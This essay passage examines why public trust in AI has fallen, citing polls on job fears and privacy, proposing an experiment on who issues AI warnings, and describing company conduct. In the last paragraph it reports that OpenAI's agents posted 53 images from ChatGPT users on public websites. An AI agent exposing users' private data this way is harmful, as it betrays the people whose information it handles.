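Worry about jobs is the most obvious explanation for the fall in trust. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and in Gallup's 2026 survey 79 per cent expected fewer jobs within ten years. The timing also fits, because among adults under 30 the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points in a year, to 75 per cent, while the share who trusted businesses with AI fell from 30 to 20 per cent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes the same combination of rising concern and worry about work. *Globally,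 More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries, so the pattern isn't limited to America.

Some of the distrust probably applies to technology companies in general. Seventy-one per cent of Americans told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure, and they could have made the same complaint about social media ten years earlier. In the King's College London survey, privacy and data security was the most common reason Britons gave for limiting their use of AI. Science fiction seems to matter less than one might expect. When Pew asked people what "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind, 29 per cent mentioned chatbots and only 8 per cent mentioned robots or films.

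An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could show people the same warning, attributed to a company, an independent scientist or an employee who had resigned, remind half of the participants about GPT-2, and compare how many in each group believed it. The Zurich experiments on headlines varied what people read about AI, but not the source of the warning or what the source stood to gain.

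AI companies have also given people reasons for distrust unrelated to doom. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public websites. The same month it announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem for most of a year with OpenAI's own software, and he asked whether the company had trained its model on his drafts. OpenAI first called this unlikely, then said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, but didn't comment on the earlier ones. Buckmaster told the *Washington Post* that he didn't believe the company.
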